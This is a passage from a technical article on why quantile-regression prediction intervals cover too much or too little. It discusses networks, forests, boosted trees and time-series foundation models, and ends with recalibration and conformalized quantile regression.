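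The proof changes the forecast for a single case. Suppose the peak winds on ten days were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 metres per second, and a model forecasts a 0.8-quantile of 8 for every day. The forecasts cover eight of the ten outcomes, as they should. On the windiest day the forecast is 2 too low, which gives a loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Raising that day's forecast to 14 makes it 4 too high, which gives a loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The total loss falls, but the forecasts now cover nine of the ten outcomes.

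| Forecasts | Outcomes covered | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 on every day | 8 of 10 | 8.00 |
| 14 on the windiest day, 8 otherwise | 9 of 10 | 7.20 |
| 10 on the windiest day, 8 otherwise | 9 of 10 | 6.40 |
| 9.9 on the windiest day, 8 otherwise | 8 of 10 | 6.48 |
| 0.9 on the calmest day, 8 otherwise | 7 of 10 | 6.68 |

The second row is the construction that produces over-coverage in the appendix to *Beyond Pinball Loss*. The last row shows that a similar change can produce under-coverage. In the second row, the changed forecast moves further from its outcome, but the loss still falls because each unit of excess adds only a quarter as much loss as a unit of shortfall. In the last three rows, the loss falls because the changed forecast moves closer to its outcome, and whether it stops just above or just below that outcome hardly affects the loss. The argument requires a model that can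 change one forecast and leave the others alone, which a large network can come close to doing but a straight line can't.

The proposition concerns a fixed set of outcomes that the second model has already seen. It doesn't contradict the result that the expected loss on new data is lowest at the true conditional quantile. But when both models are imperfect, the one with the lower expected loss can have the worse coverage. Suppose the outcome is a centre plus noise, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is the 0.9-quantile. A forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution always issues 1.81, which has 90% coverage and an expected loss of 0.248. A second forecaster knows the centre each time and adds 1.00 to it. This bound covers only 84% of outcomes, but its expected loss is 0.183, because knowing the centre reduces the loss by more than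 the too-small margin increases it. Adding 1.28 instead would restore 90% coverage and reduce the loss further, to 0.176.

Chung and colleagues showed a similar pattern during training. They took Boston housing data, replaced the outcomes with a smooth function of the features plus uniform noise, and trained a network on the quantile loss. On test data, the loss kept falling while calibration got worse. By the time the validation loss was lowest, the intervals were narrower than the true spread of the noise. This is probably because the network was still improving its estimate of the centre, which lowered the loss more than the overly narrow intervals raised it.

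Their results on real data are mixed. They compared a network trained on the quantile loss with a two-stage method on eight small benchmark datasets. The two-stage method estimates quantiles from the residuals of neighbouring cases, then trains a network to reproduce those quantiles. It was better calibrated on all eight datasets. It also had the lower quantile loss on test data for seven of them, so a forecaster choosing by test loss would have picked the better-calibrated model in those seven cases.

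The conflict did appear on a much larger dataset of 100,000 training examples from a nuclear fusion experiment. The network trained on the quantile loss had the lowest test loss for all ten target variables. A competing model, trained on a loss that combines calibration and sharpness, was better calibrated for eight of them and had wider intervals for all ten. So the test loss is useful for comparing models, but a forecaster who needs a particular coverage has to measure coverage separately.

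### Early stopping, dropout and penalties

Romano and colleagues found much less under-coverage than Bai and colleagues did. Their networks had the same shape as the narrower ones in the table. Across eleven datasets, including all six in the table, their 90% intervals covered 88.5% of test outcomes on average. The 95% upper bounds from Bai and colleagues' narrow networks covered 90.5% on average. If lower bounds missed as often, a 90% interval made from two such bounds would cover about 81%.

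The main difference is the training. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to decide when to stop, put a small penalty on the size of the coefficients, and applied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. They also used a different optimizer and five other datasets, so these precautions may not account for the whole difference.

Early stopping helps because networks tend to learn broad patterns before they start to match individual outcomes. Dropout can even push coverage above the stated level. It switches units on and off during training, which makes the forecasts vary, so an upper bound has to sit higher to stay above 95% of outcomes. The bound stays higher when the network makes real forecasts, even though all its units are then on and the variation is gone.

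With careful tuning, coverage is too high on some datasets and too low on others. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) trained networks with dropout on twelve datasets and measured the coverage of 90% intervals over ten runs each. Average coverage ranged from 86.7% to 93.1%. It was above 90% on five datasets, within a tenth of a percentage point of 90% on two, and below 90% on the other five. But they had used validation data to select the narrowest intervals that reached the target coverage. This is already a form of correction, so we can learn little from these results about how the quantile loss performs by itself.

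Choosing the narrowest interval can also cause under-coverage. Pouplin and colleagues tested networks that learn every quantile level at once, so the forecaster can choose among many pairs of levels that should each enclose 90% of outcomes. Intervals between the 5% and 95% quantiles missed the target by 2.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the narrowest pair for each case increased the average error to 3.7 points. The narrowest of many candidates is often one whose width the network has underestimated.

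Penalties are also less reliable in networks that learn every level at once. The appendix to *Beyond Pinball Loss* tests two kinds of penalty on coefficient size, and dropout, at 40 strengths each. Even the best-calibrated result was worse than using no regularization on five of eight datasets, although many of the differences were within the noise. Intervals became narrower on five datasets and wider on one. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that these networks take the quantile level as an input, so a penalty that makes the forecasts change less with the features also makes them change less with the level. This pulls the 5% and 95% quantiles together.

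Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 95% intervals from quantile networks covered anywhere from well below 50% to the stated 95% of outcomes, depending on the settings. A coverage figure for neural networks therefore means little unless the training procedure is also reported.

### Why forests often cover too much

In the same comparison by Romano and colleagues, quantile forests, which don't minimize the quantile loss, covered 92.6% of outcomes at the 90% level. A forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts the training examples into leaves, which are small groups with similar features. For a new case, the forest weights each training outcome by how often it shares a leaf with that case, then computes the quantiles of the weighted outcomes.

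The neighbours' outcomes are more spread out than the possible outcomes for the new case, because the neighbours differ from it in their expected outcomes as well as in their noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the neighbours' expected outcomes vary around that of the new case with a standard deviation of 0.5. The neighbours' outcomes then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. For normal distributions, an interval containing 90% of these outcomes would have a 93.4% chance of covering the new one.

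This over-coverage depends on averaging over many trees. In a single tree, new cases are scattered across a leaf in the same way as the training examples, so some lie near its edge, where the interval fits them badly. The poor coverage there cancels out the over-coverage near the middle. Different trees put the edges in different places, so the combined neighbourhood is roughly centred on the new case.

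The forests' extra coverage came with intervals that were 50% wider than the networks' on average. For normally distributed errors, raising coverage from 88.5% to 92.6% takes only 13% more width, so most of the additional width seems to reflect less precise forecasts.

Random forest intervals can also cover too little. Smaller leaves group more similar observations but provide fewer outcomes for estimating a quantile. In *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), 80% intervals from forests with default settings covered 80.3% on average, but individual results ranged from 69.8% to 90.4%. Tuning the forests for quantile estimation reduced the standard deviation of coverage from 3.5 percentage points to 2.0.

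### Crossing quantiles

If a model estimates the two ends of an interval separately, the lower end can come out above the upper one, which is called quantile crossing. Such an interval contains no values, so it always counts as a miss. Forests avoid the problem because they compute both ends from the same weighted outcomes.

Quantile crossing is a minor cause of under-coverage for wide intervals. Romano and colleagues found that their networks' 5% and 95% quantiles crossed very rarely. Correcting the crossings reduced the average width from 1.49 to 1.41 and left coverage about the same. Crossing is a greater risk when the two levels are close together, or when a model nearly passes through its training points and so squeezes its quantiles together.

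Preventing crossings doesn't guarantee coverage either. Pouplin and colleagues tested a type of network designed to keep its quantiles in order. Its intervals between the 5% and 95% quantiles covered from 62% to 99% of outcomes across nine datasets, and less than 80% on five of them.

### Boosted trees and thin tails

Extreme quantiles are hard for any flexible model to estimate because few outcomes lie near them. Among 100 similar cases, about five lie above the 0.95-quantile and one above the 0.99-quantile. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a quantile estimated from those 100 cases has a standard error of about 0.13 at the median, 0.21 at the 0.95 level and 0.37 at the 0.99 level. The errors are larger in a long tail. In simulations by Pouplin and colleagues with a skewed distribution, estimates of the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles varied more from sample to sample than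 estimates of the ends of the narrowest interval with the same coverage. Those ends lie where outcomes are denser.

Flexible models make under-coverage worse by dividing the data into small groups. Suppose a tree's leaf contains ten training outcomes. Its fitted 5% and 95% quantiles are the smallest and largest of these, and a new outcome from the same distribution falls between them with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The leaf's 90% interval therefore under-covers by about 8 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the further under-coverage caused by choosing the tree's splits to fit the same outcomes.

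Gradient boosting is particularly prone to this problem. It builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees, so later trees can fit noise in small leaves. *Beyond Pinball Loss* compares 95% intervals in its appendix, accepting only settings with validation coverage between 92.5% and 97.5%. No setting for boosted trees met this condition on five of the eight datasets, and no setting for forests met it on two. On the other three datasets, the accepted boosted models covered 89%, 93% and 95% of test outcomes. The comparison doesn't show whether the rejected settings covered too much or too little.

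*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 81 datasets, with up to about 5,000 training examples each. It compares XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, and RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data, both trained on the quantile loss averaged over 199 levels, with BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees and doesn't use the quantile loss. At the 90% level, XGBoost under-covered severely even though its intervals were the widest, RealMLP under-covered mildly, and BART over-covered.

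The table below gives median results. The total coverage error is the sum of two gaps between the coverage of the 90% intervals and 90%, one over all test cases and one within a poorly covered group. Zhao and colleagues searched half of the test cases for this group and measured its coverage on the other half. The next column gives the largest difference, across the levels, between the quantile level and the share of outcomes at or below the fitted quantile. R² measures the accuracy of the point forecasts, with 1 being perfect.

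| Method | Total coverage error (points) | Largest gap at any level (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, fixed settings | 34.9 | 35.5 | 0.57 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 23.7 | 19.0 | 0.74 |
| RealMLP, fixed settings | 11.5 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 11.3 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| BART | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.85 |
| Seven pretrained models | 5.0 to 6.1 | 4.4 to 5.4 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

XGBoost's point forecasts were also the least accurate, so many of its intervals were probably wide but in the wrong place. Restoring coverage by widening them further would take a lot of extra width. The design may also have put boosting at a disadvantage, because all 199 levels had to share a single stopping point and a limit of 256 rounds. Someone who needs only two quantiles could tune each one separately. *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which uses quantile networks, forests and XGBoost to estimate the rates of ten physical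 processes, reports less extreme results, with coverage of its 90% intervals ranging from 84% to 94%.

The pretrained models in the last row came closest to the stated level, with much narrower intervals than XGBoost or BART. These large networks take a new dataset's training examples as input and make forecasts without adjusting their coefficients. They typically learn from many other datasets by predicting outcomes that are not among the input examples, so their training penalizes intervals that are too narrow for new outcomes. Ordinary quantile regression instead measures its loss on the same outcomes it is fitting.

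## Forecasts over time: changing conditions, longer horizons and pretrained models

The causes of under-coverage described so far apply even when new outcomes come from the same source as the training data. Forecasts over time face further problems. The future can differ from the past, observations close together in time carry overlapping information, and some methods don't properly account for uncertainty when forecasting many steps ahead. Large pretrained models largely avoid the estimation problem, so they are a useful test of how much under-coverage remains without it. Over short horizons, their intervals cover more than the stated level in some cases and less in others.

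### Changes in spread and level

Suppose the errors in a wind forecast are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Intervals of ±1.645 around the point forecast then cover 90% of outcomes. If the standard deviation later grows by a fifth while the intervals stay the same, coverage falls to 83%, and if it shrinks by a fifth, coverage rises to 96%. If each happens half the time, coverage averages 89.5%, so equal changes in both directions still lower it slightly. This shortfall grows quickly with the size of the change.

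| Change in spread | Coverage if it grows (%) | Coverage if it shrinks (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 86.5 | 93.2 | 89.9 |
| One fifth | 83.0 | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| One half | 72.7 | 99.9 | 86.3 |

The reason is similar to the one for slope errors. Few outcomes lie beyond the ends of a 90% interval, so it can gain little coverage when the spread shrinks. An 80% interval has more outcomes beyond its ends. It covers 71.4% of outcomes when the spread grows by a fifth and 89.1% when the spread shrinks by a fifth, an average of 80.3%. With normal errors, small balanced changes in spread lower average coverage only if the stated level is above about 84%.

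A change in the level of the series is worse, because it lowers the interval's coverage whether the level rises or falls. If outcomes move half a standard deviation up or down and the forecasts don't follow, the 90% interval covers 85.8%. A move of one standard deviation reduces this to 73.6%. For a single upper bound, however, a downward move raises coverage.

These losses come from changes that neither the features nor the training data reveal, such as a new electricity tariff that alters when people use power. Seasonal changes in volatility need not cause them. *Tailoring the Tails* (Manzoni and Baviera, 2024) shows that electricity consumption in New England varies more around its seasonal pattern at some times of year than at others. A model with the date as a feature can learn to widen its intervals in the more volatile months. Even without the date, a model trained on several full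 years would have about the right coverage on average, because the training data contain volatile and quiet months in the same proportions as the future.

### Dependent observations

A year of hourly data has 8,760 observations, but they carry as much information as far fewer independent ones if each hour's error resembles the last. For example, if the errors are normal, have a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, and depend on the past only through the previous error, then 1,000 of them estimate the mean error about as precisely as 53 independent errors would. For estimating the share of outcomes above a 95% bound, they are equivalent to about 115 independent errors, because exceedances of the bound are less correlated from hour to hour than the errors are.

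When errors are dependent over time, estimated quantiles are less precise, which lowers coverage. A model with 20 coefficients and 1,000 hourly examples has a κ of 20/1,000 = 0.02, but may under-cover as if κ were several times larger. This is only a rough guide, since the finite-data formula assumes independent examples. Only the dependence left in the errors matters, so including the latest observations as features often removes much of the problem.

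Dependence also makes coverage harder to measure. With the same correlation, the measured coverage of an accurate 95% bound over 1,000 hours (about six weeks) has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for independent hours. An accurate bound may therefore cover only 92% of the hours in that period by chance.

### Ten methods for one power link

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, published a comparison in March 2026 that shows how some of these causes combine. It needs to forecast the flow that a balancing market will send through the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark. The cables' available capacity can change every quarter of an hour, and the flow is easy to predict when little capacity is available. Statnett tested ten ways of making 80% intervals on about 5,600 quarter-hours, or 58 days. The table shows six of them, plus a final row that uses the available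 capacity itself as the interval. A lower interval score is better.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average width (MW) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the training data | 74 | 146 | 307 |
| Errors on held-out data | 80 | 175 | 301 |
| Errors in the last 20 quarter-hours | 56 | 148 | 413 |
| Bayesian neural network, skewed noise | 76 | 180 | 308 |
| Boosted trees with quantile loss | 80 | 151 | 218 |
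| The same trees with a conformal correction | 81 | 155 | 218 |
| Available capacity | 100 | 304 | 304 |

The first three methods add the 10% and 90% quantiles of past errors to the same point forecast. Using held-out errors instead of training errors raised coverage by six percentage points, because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data it was fitted to.

The method based on the last 20 quarter-hours was meant to follow changing conditions, but it had by far the worst coverage. The small sample explains only part of this. If the errors were independent and conditions were constant, an 80% interval based on 20 errors would cover about 76%. The other 20 points of lost coverage come mainly from lag. In one example, the forecasts became almost perfect at about 06:30, but the interval didn't narrow until around 11:30. The same delay leaves the interval too narrow when the flow becomes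 unpredictable again.

Boosted trees trained on the quantile loss had 80% coverage and by far the best score, whereas XGBoost in the previous section covered far too little. Statnett fitted a separate model for each end, at less extreme quantile levels, and the features included the available capacity, so most changes in spread were predictable. Many flows are also exactly zero or at the capacity limits. One end of the interval was often at zero, and if outcomes exactly on an end count as covered, coverage looks better than the model's estimate of the uncertainty justifies.

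The conformal correction widened the interval by about 2 MW on each side and raised coverage from 80.2% to 81.3%, slightly further from the stated 80%. Statnett attributed this to chance differences between the periods used for correction and testing. The test period was only 58 days, so it can't show how the trees would perform if the market changed.

The intervals in the last row span the whole available range, so the flow can never fall outside them. But intervals that wide would lead the grid operator to take expensive measures against very unlikely overloads.

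### Forty years of forecasting competitions

Under-coverage in forecasting predates neural networks and isn't limited to the quantile loss. The M competitions ask entrants to forecast large collections of series whose later values the organisers hold back. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, checked intervals for the 1,001 series in the first competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to its theoretical value on the data used for fitting, but much higher in forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

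Deliberately conservative intervals did not always prevent undercoverage. Free Range Statistics' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* tested a conservative way of combining intervals on data from the first and third M competitions and a tourism competition. For non-seasonal series, the intervals covered too little in all three datasets, at both the 80% and 95% levels. For seasonal series, they often covered too much at the 80% level.

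The fourth competition, M4, held in 2018, was the first to evaluate intervals as well as point forecasts. It ranked them by a scaled interval score and also reported the gap between each method's coverage and 95%. The two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also got their 95% intervals right. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, they were the first methods the organisers knew of that had done so, "rather than underestimating the uncertainty considerably". Smyl (2020), *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the winner, which combined a neural network with a standard statistical method for tracking level and seasonality. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods with one machine learning method.

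The M5 competition came closer to quantile regression by asking entrants for nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, of 42,840 series of Walmart sales (*The M5 uncertainty competition*). *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that boosted trees dominated the top ranks. But *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) argues that most of the popular tree methods used loss functions unsuited to the data, which have many days with no sales and more variation than simple count models allow.

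Coverage is hard to interpret when many outcomes are zero. Suppose an item sells nothing on 60% of days. Its true 0.025-, 0.25- and 0.5-quantiles are all zero, and 60% of outcomes are at or below each of them. A 95% interval between the true 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles has no outcomes below it, so it covers at least 97.5% of them. Since even a perfect forecast over-covers, a forecast that covers exactly 95% may be flawed and match the stated level by accident.

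### Pretrained models over short horizons

The newest forecasting models are time-series foundation models, large networks trained on many series from different fields. They can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Many of them output quantiles directly and are trained by minimising the quantile loss. If that loss caused under-coverage wherever it was used, the intervals from these models should also cover too little.

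Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five such models on six datasets, forecasting 64 steps ahead. They measured calibration error as the gap between the quantile level and the share of outcomes at or below the fitted quantile, averaged over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. To see whether the intervals covered too much or too little, they subtracted the stated level from the actual coverage of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals and averaged the differences, so a negative value in the table means under-coverage. They trained N-BEATS, an older type of network, separately on each dataset, also with quantile loss.

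| Dataset | Step | Calibration error, five pretrained models (points) | Coverage minus stated level, five pretrained models (points) | Coverage minus stated level, N-BEATS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | Hour | 1.2 to 1.5 | −0.7 to +2.4 | +4.0 |
| Shop sales | Day | 3.1 to 5.2 | −5.1 to +2.6 | +20.3 |
| Glucose levels | 5 minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | −3.4 to +5.0 | +17.2 |
| Heart rate | Second | 4.8 to 7.7 | −10.5 to +6.1 | +24.3 |
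| Crime reports | Day | 1.4 to 3.5 | −1.5 to +4.1 | +20.7 |
| Patent filings | Month | 15.4 to 25.9 | −20.1 to −2.8 | −32.2 |

Outside the patent data, the pretrained models' calibration error was 5 points or less in 20 of 25 cases. They covered too little in 9 cases, too much in 15, and matched the stated level in one. Whether a model covered too much or too little depended partly on the model. TiRex covered slightly too much on all five of these datasets, while YingLong covered too little on four. N-BEATS covered too much on every dataset except patents, by 17 to 24 points on four of them, so even a network trained on one modest dataset with quantile loss doesn't always cover too little.

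Adler and colleagues suggest that the models avoid systematic overconfidence because they minimise a loss that rewards calibration. To show that this needn't be the quantile loss, they kept each model's main network and trained new output layers for it. Layers that output a heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture of distributions were about as well calibrated as layers that output quantiles. Only layers that output a normal distribution did worse, and their intervals covered too much.

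The estimation effect should be smaller in pretrained forecasting models for two reasons. Each coefficient is estimated from many more examples than a single series could provide. Like the pretrained models in the previous section, these models also learn by predicting values outside their input, which penalises intervals that are too narrow.

More data can't reveal that a particular series is about to change. At best, the model learns how often series of that kind change and widens its intervals by a suitable average amount. Those intervals would be too wide for a series that stays stable and too narrow for one that changes.

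The results on artificial data fit this account. Adler and colleagues generated one series of pure noise and another in which each value depended on the one before. The process behind each series never changed. The pretrained models' calibration errors were 0.4 to 1.2 points on the noise and 0.8 to 3.3 points on the other series. N-BEATS, trained on the first 1,440 values, covered too little by 11 and 26 points respectively. So when the process doesn't change, the pretrained models come much closer to their stated levels than a network fitted to a single series.

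All seven methods covered too little on the patent data, which were the hardest case. The data are monthly, so 64 steps is more than five years. The pretrained models' intervals were only about a tenth as wide as the spread of the actual values, and their point forecasts were also poor. A shift in level over those years could produce this pattern, but Adler and colleagues left the effect of changing conditions to future work.

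Their comparison with traditional methods is less convincing. On the pure noise, the intervals from ARIMA, a standard statistical model, were about twice as wide as they should have been and covered 24 percentage points more than the stated level. ARIMA should handle pure noise almost perfectly, so the error more likely comes from how they set it up or ran it than from the method itself.

### Long horizons and discarded uncertainty

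Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, they add their own forecasts to the history and forecast again. The simplest version adds only the median or mean, so the model then uses an uncertain forecast as if it were an observed value.

A random walk shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose a series changes at each step by an independent normal amount with standard deviation 1. Its value h steps ahead has standard deviation √h. A model that uses this exact distribution forecasts 64 steps, adds the medians to the history, and forecasts the next 64.

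| Steps ahead | True standard deviation | Standard deviation in the forecast | Coverage of 90% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 90 |
| 65 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 76 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 59 |

At step 65 the model treats the forecast for step 64 as known, so its interval shrinks to the width of a one-step forecast. The interval widens again over the next 64 steps but stays too narrow. The model in this example is perfect, so all of the lost coverage comes from how the forecasts are joined.

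TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt, two of the models that Adler and colleagues tested, normally continue in this way. Moirai 2.0 copies the history once for each of its nine quantiles, adds a different quantile forecast to each copy, and reduces the resulting 81 forecasts for each step to nine. A third approach samples many possible futures, continues each one separately, and computes the quantiles across all of them.

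Adler and colleagues compared the second and third approaches on forecasts of 256 steps. All the models that used their own forecasts as input were consistently overconfident. With Moirai's approach and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points below the stated level. Longer blocks reduced the problem because the model reuses its own output less often. Sampling many futures was better calibrated but takes more computation.

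Sampling doesn't restore all the uncertainty. Within a block, the models treat each step as independent given the past. A sampled future can therefore jump between high and low values as a real series wouldn't, and the models then forecast the next block from this unrealistic history. TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without feeding their own forecasts back in. They tended to be better calibrated and showed no strong bias toward covering too little or too much.

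### Errors that cancel in the average

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), a study of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, gives a less favourable picture of short-range forecasts. It measures calibration error in three ways, each letting errors cancel less than the one before. The first, the pooled error, combines all forecasts and all steps ahead. The second calculates the error separately for each step ahead, then averages the results. The third also separates forecasts by the predicted value of the quantile, so that the errors of high and low forecasts can't cancel.

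| How the models represent uncertainty | Number of models | Pooled error (points) | Error by step (points) | Error by step and predicted value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles, trained with quantile loss | 5 | 5.0 to 7.4 | 8.0 to 10.1 | 11.6 to 12.5 |
| Standard distributions or mixtures | 5 | 4.8 to 5.4 | 7.8 to 8.6 | 12.0 to 12.8 |
| Probabilities for ranges of values | 3 | 6.3 to 10.4 | 8.7 to 12.5 | 12.0 to 15.2 |
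| Sampled futures (Sundial) | 1 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Some of the increase from left to right is noise, since dividing the data more finely makes every estimate less certain. Statistical tests found real differences between steps in 82% of the model and dataset pairs that could be tested, and between high and low forecasts in 65%. Correlation between errors at successive steps weakens these tests. In a simulation where errors varied with the predicted value, the relevant test detected this variation every time when successive errors were independent, but only 48% of the time when their correlation was 0.9.

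The table shows only the size of the errors, but results for extreme quantiles show their direction for the two worst families of models. At the 1% level, the average error was 13 points for Chronos-T5-Small and 15 points for Sundial. If no outcomes fall below a 1% quantile, the error is only one point, so errors this large mean that far too many outcomes fell below it. Likewise, the errors of 7 and 13 points at the 99% level mean that far too many outcomes fell above that quantile. Intervals between these two quantiles, which should cover 98% of outcomes, must have missed about 18% to 22% for Chronos-T5-Small and 26% to 30% for Sundial. Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40%.

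The worst under-coverage in the study can't be blamed on quantile loss, because the two models that showed it, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, aren't trained with it. Chronos-T5 learns probabilities for ranges of values, and Sundial learns to generate whole future sequences. Chronos-2 does use quantile loss, and its error at both extreme levels was only about one point, small enough that it could be in either direction.

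A badly calibrated forecast can look almost perfect when positive and negative errors cancel out. For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of 0.8 points, but its errors at particular hours of the day were as large as 38 points, some positive and some negative. Someone planning for the morning rush hour would have faced the full error for those hours.

The study also found that forecasts tended to be too extreme. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds were above its 90% quantile. In both cases, the outcome was often closer to normal than forecast, but this didn't show in the average because opposite errors elsewhere offset it.

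Seasons can have the same effect in simpler models. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports a method whose 95% intervals covered 93% of outcomes over the year across 23 countries. Coverage was 85% from December to February and 99% from September to November.

Calibration also deteriorates with distance. The November study compared short, medium and long forecasts on the 21 configurations that had all three.

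| Forecast length | Average number of steps | Pooled error (points) | Error by step (points) | Error at the worst step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| Medium | 491 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| Long | 737 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The worst-step figures would rise somewhat even without a real decline, because the maximum of 737 noisy estimates is usually larger than the maximum of 49. The increase in the pooled error is stronger evidence of a real decline.

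### Recalibrating on the past

A forecaster can correct a pretrained model without retraining it by checking its quantiles against past outcomes and relabelling them. On daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes. In the earliest fifth of the forecasts, 5% of outcomes fell at or below the model's 2.1% quantile and 95% at or below its 97.5% quantile. Using these two quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval raised coverage on the later forecasts to 91%.

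The gains across the whole study were smaller. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested this kind of relabelling on 42 configurations, always learning the correction from a fifth of the data. The correction reduced the pooled error by 37% when that fifth came from the past and by 67% when it came from random points throughout the period.

The likely reason is drift, meaning that conditions change over time. Random points include some just before and just after each test forecast, so the correction reflects the conditions under which the model is tested. A correction learned only from the past can't do this, and it achieved slightly more than half the improvement of the random version. This suggests that a large part of the models' miscalibration is specific to a period rather than fixed. A real forecaster has only past data, so 37% is the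 more realistic figure. Online conformal methods, which keep adjusting as outcomes arrive, are one response to drift.

The comparison probably understates the effect of drift. Eleven of the 42 configurations contain only one forecast per series, so their corrections came from other series rather than earlier periods.

Some models depended much more on recent data than others. For Sundial, a correction fitted on past data removed 58% of the pooled error, and one fitted on randomly chosen data removed 83%. For Chronos-Bolt-Base, they removed 12% and 52%. Sundial's intervals are so narrow that widening them helps in almost any period. Chronos-Bolt-Base starts with much smaller errors, which seem to change over time, so a correction from an earlier period is often out of date.

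Relabelling also can't correct errors that differ from one step to another. It moves the quantiles for every step in the same direction, so if coverage is too low at 8 a.m. and too high at midnight, improving one makes the other worse. The study proved that the error by step cannot fall below half the amount that pooling hides. In the Seattle example with errors of up to 38 points, a correction learned from the earliest forecasts raised the error by step in later forecasts from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

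## Correcting the coverage gap

Relabelling replaces a model's 5% quantile with a more extreme one that the model already provides. Similarly, a forecaster who fits the quantiles can fit at a more extreme level from the start. The main alternative is to fit at the usual level and then move the ends of the interval by an amount learned from held-out cases. This adjustment guarantees the stated coverage on average for any model, including a neural network, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones.

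### Fitting at a higher level

A linear bound fitted at level a covers about a − (a − 1/2)κ of new outcomes, where κ is the number of coefficients per training example. To find the level that gives a coverage of τ, we solve

a − (a − 1/2)κ = τ.

Collecting the terms in a gives a(1 − κ) = τ − κ/2, so the level to fit is

a = (τ − κ/2)/(1 − κ).

For a target of 0.9 at κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9, or 0.944. A bound fitted at that level loses 0.444 × 0.1, or about 0.044, so its coverage is 0.9. Gibbs and colleagues credit this adjustment to Bai and colleagues but print it with 1 − κ/2 in the denominator. That must be a misprint, because it would give a level of 0.895, which is below the target.

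The adjustment leaves all the data available for fitting, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the formula is. In the medical survey described earlier, linear bounds at κ = 0.1 covered 88.7% of outcomes instead of the predicted 86%, so raising the level to 0.944 would probably have made them cover too much.

Gibbs and colleagues avoid the formula by measuring leave-one-out coverage at different levels and choosing the level whose coverage is closest to the target. Leave-one-out coverage normally rises with the level, so a simple search finds the right one. Each level tried requires only one fit, because the signs of the dual values from that fit give the leave-one-out coverage.

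Raising the level can increase leave-one-out coverage only to 1 − κ. At a level very close to 1, no training point lies above the fitted surface and d points lie on it. Leaving out any one of those d points lets the surface drop below it, so that point is not covered.

| κ | Level to fit for 90% coverage | Level to fit for 95% coverage | Highest coverage at any level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.908 | 0.959 | 98 |
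| 0.05 | 0.921 | 0.974 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 90 |

Simulations by Gibbs and colleagues agree with this ceiling. For a 90% bound, their search found a level that restored coverage when κ was 0.1 or less. Above that, it returned levels close to 1 and the bound still covered too little. A 90% interval reaches the limit at a smaller κ, about 0.05, because each of its ends has to cover 95%.

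### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't depend on κ or on the kind of model. Conformalized quantile regression has four steps.

1. Split the training data at random, and fit the lower and upper quantiles on one part only.
2. For each of the m held-out points, calculate the lower end minus the outcome and the outcome minus the upper end. The larger of the two is the point's score. It is positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
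3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)c rounded up to a whole number and c is the stated level.
4. In every new interval, lower the lower end and raise the upper end by this amount. If it is negative, the interval becomes narrower.

Suppose a forecaster has fitted 80% intervals for peak wind, in metres per second, and held out nine days.

| Day | Fitted interval | Peak wind | Score |
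|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 10 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 6 to 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 to 11 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 to 7 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 6 | 8 to 18 | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 4 to 9 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 7 to 15 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| 9 | 3 to 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

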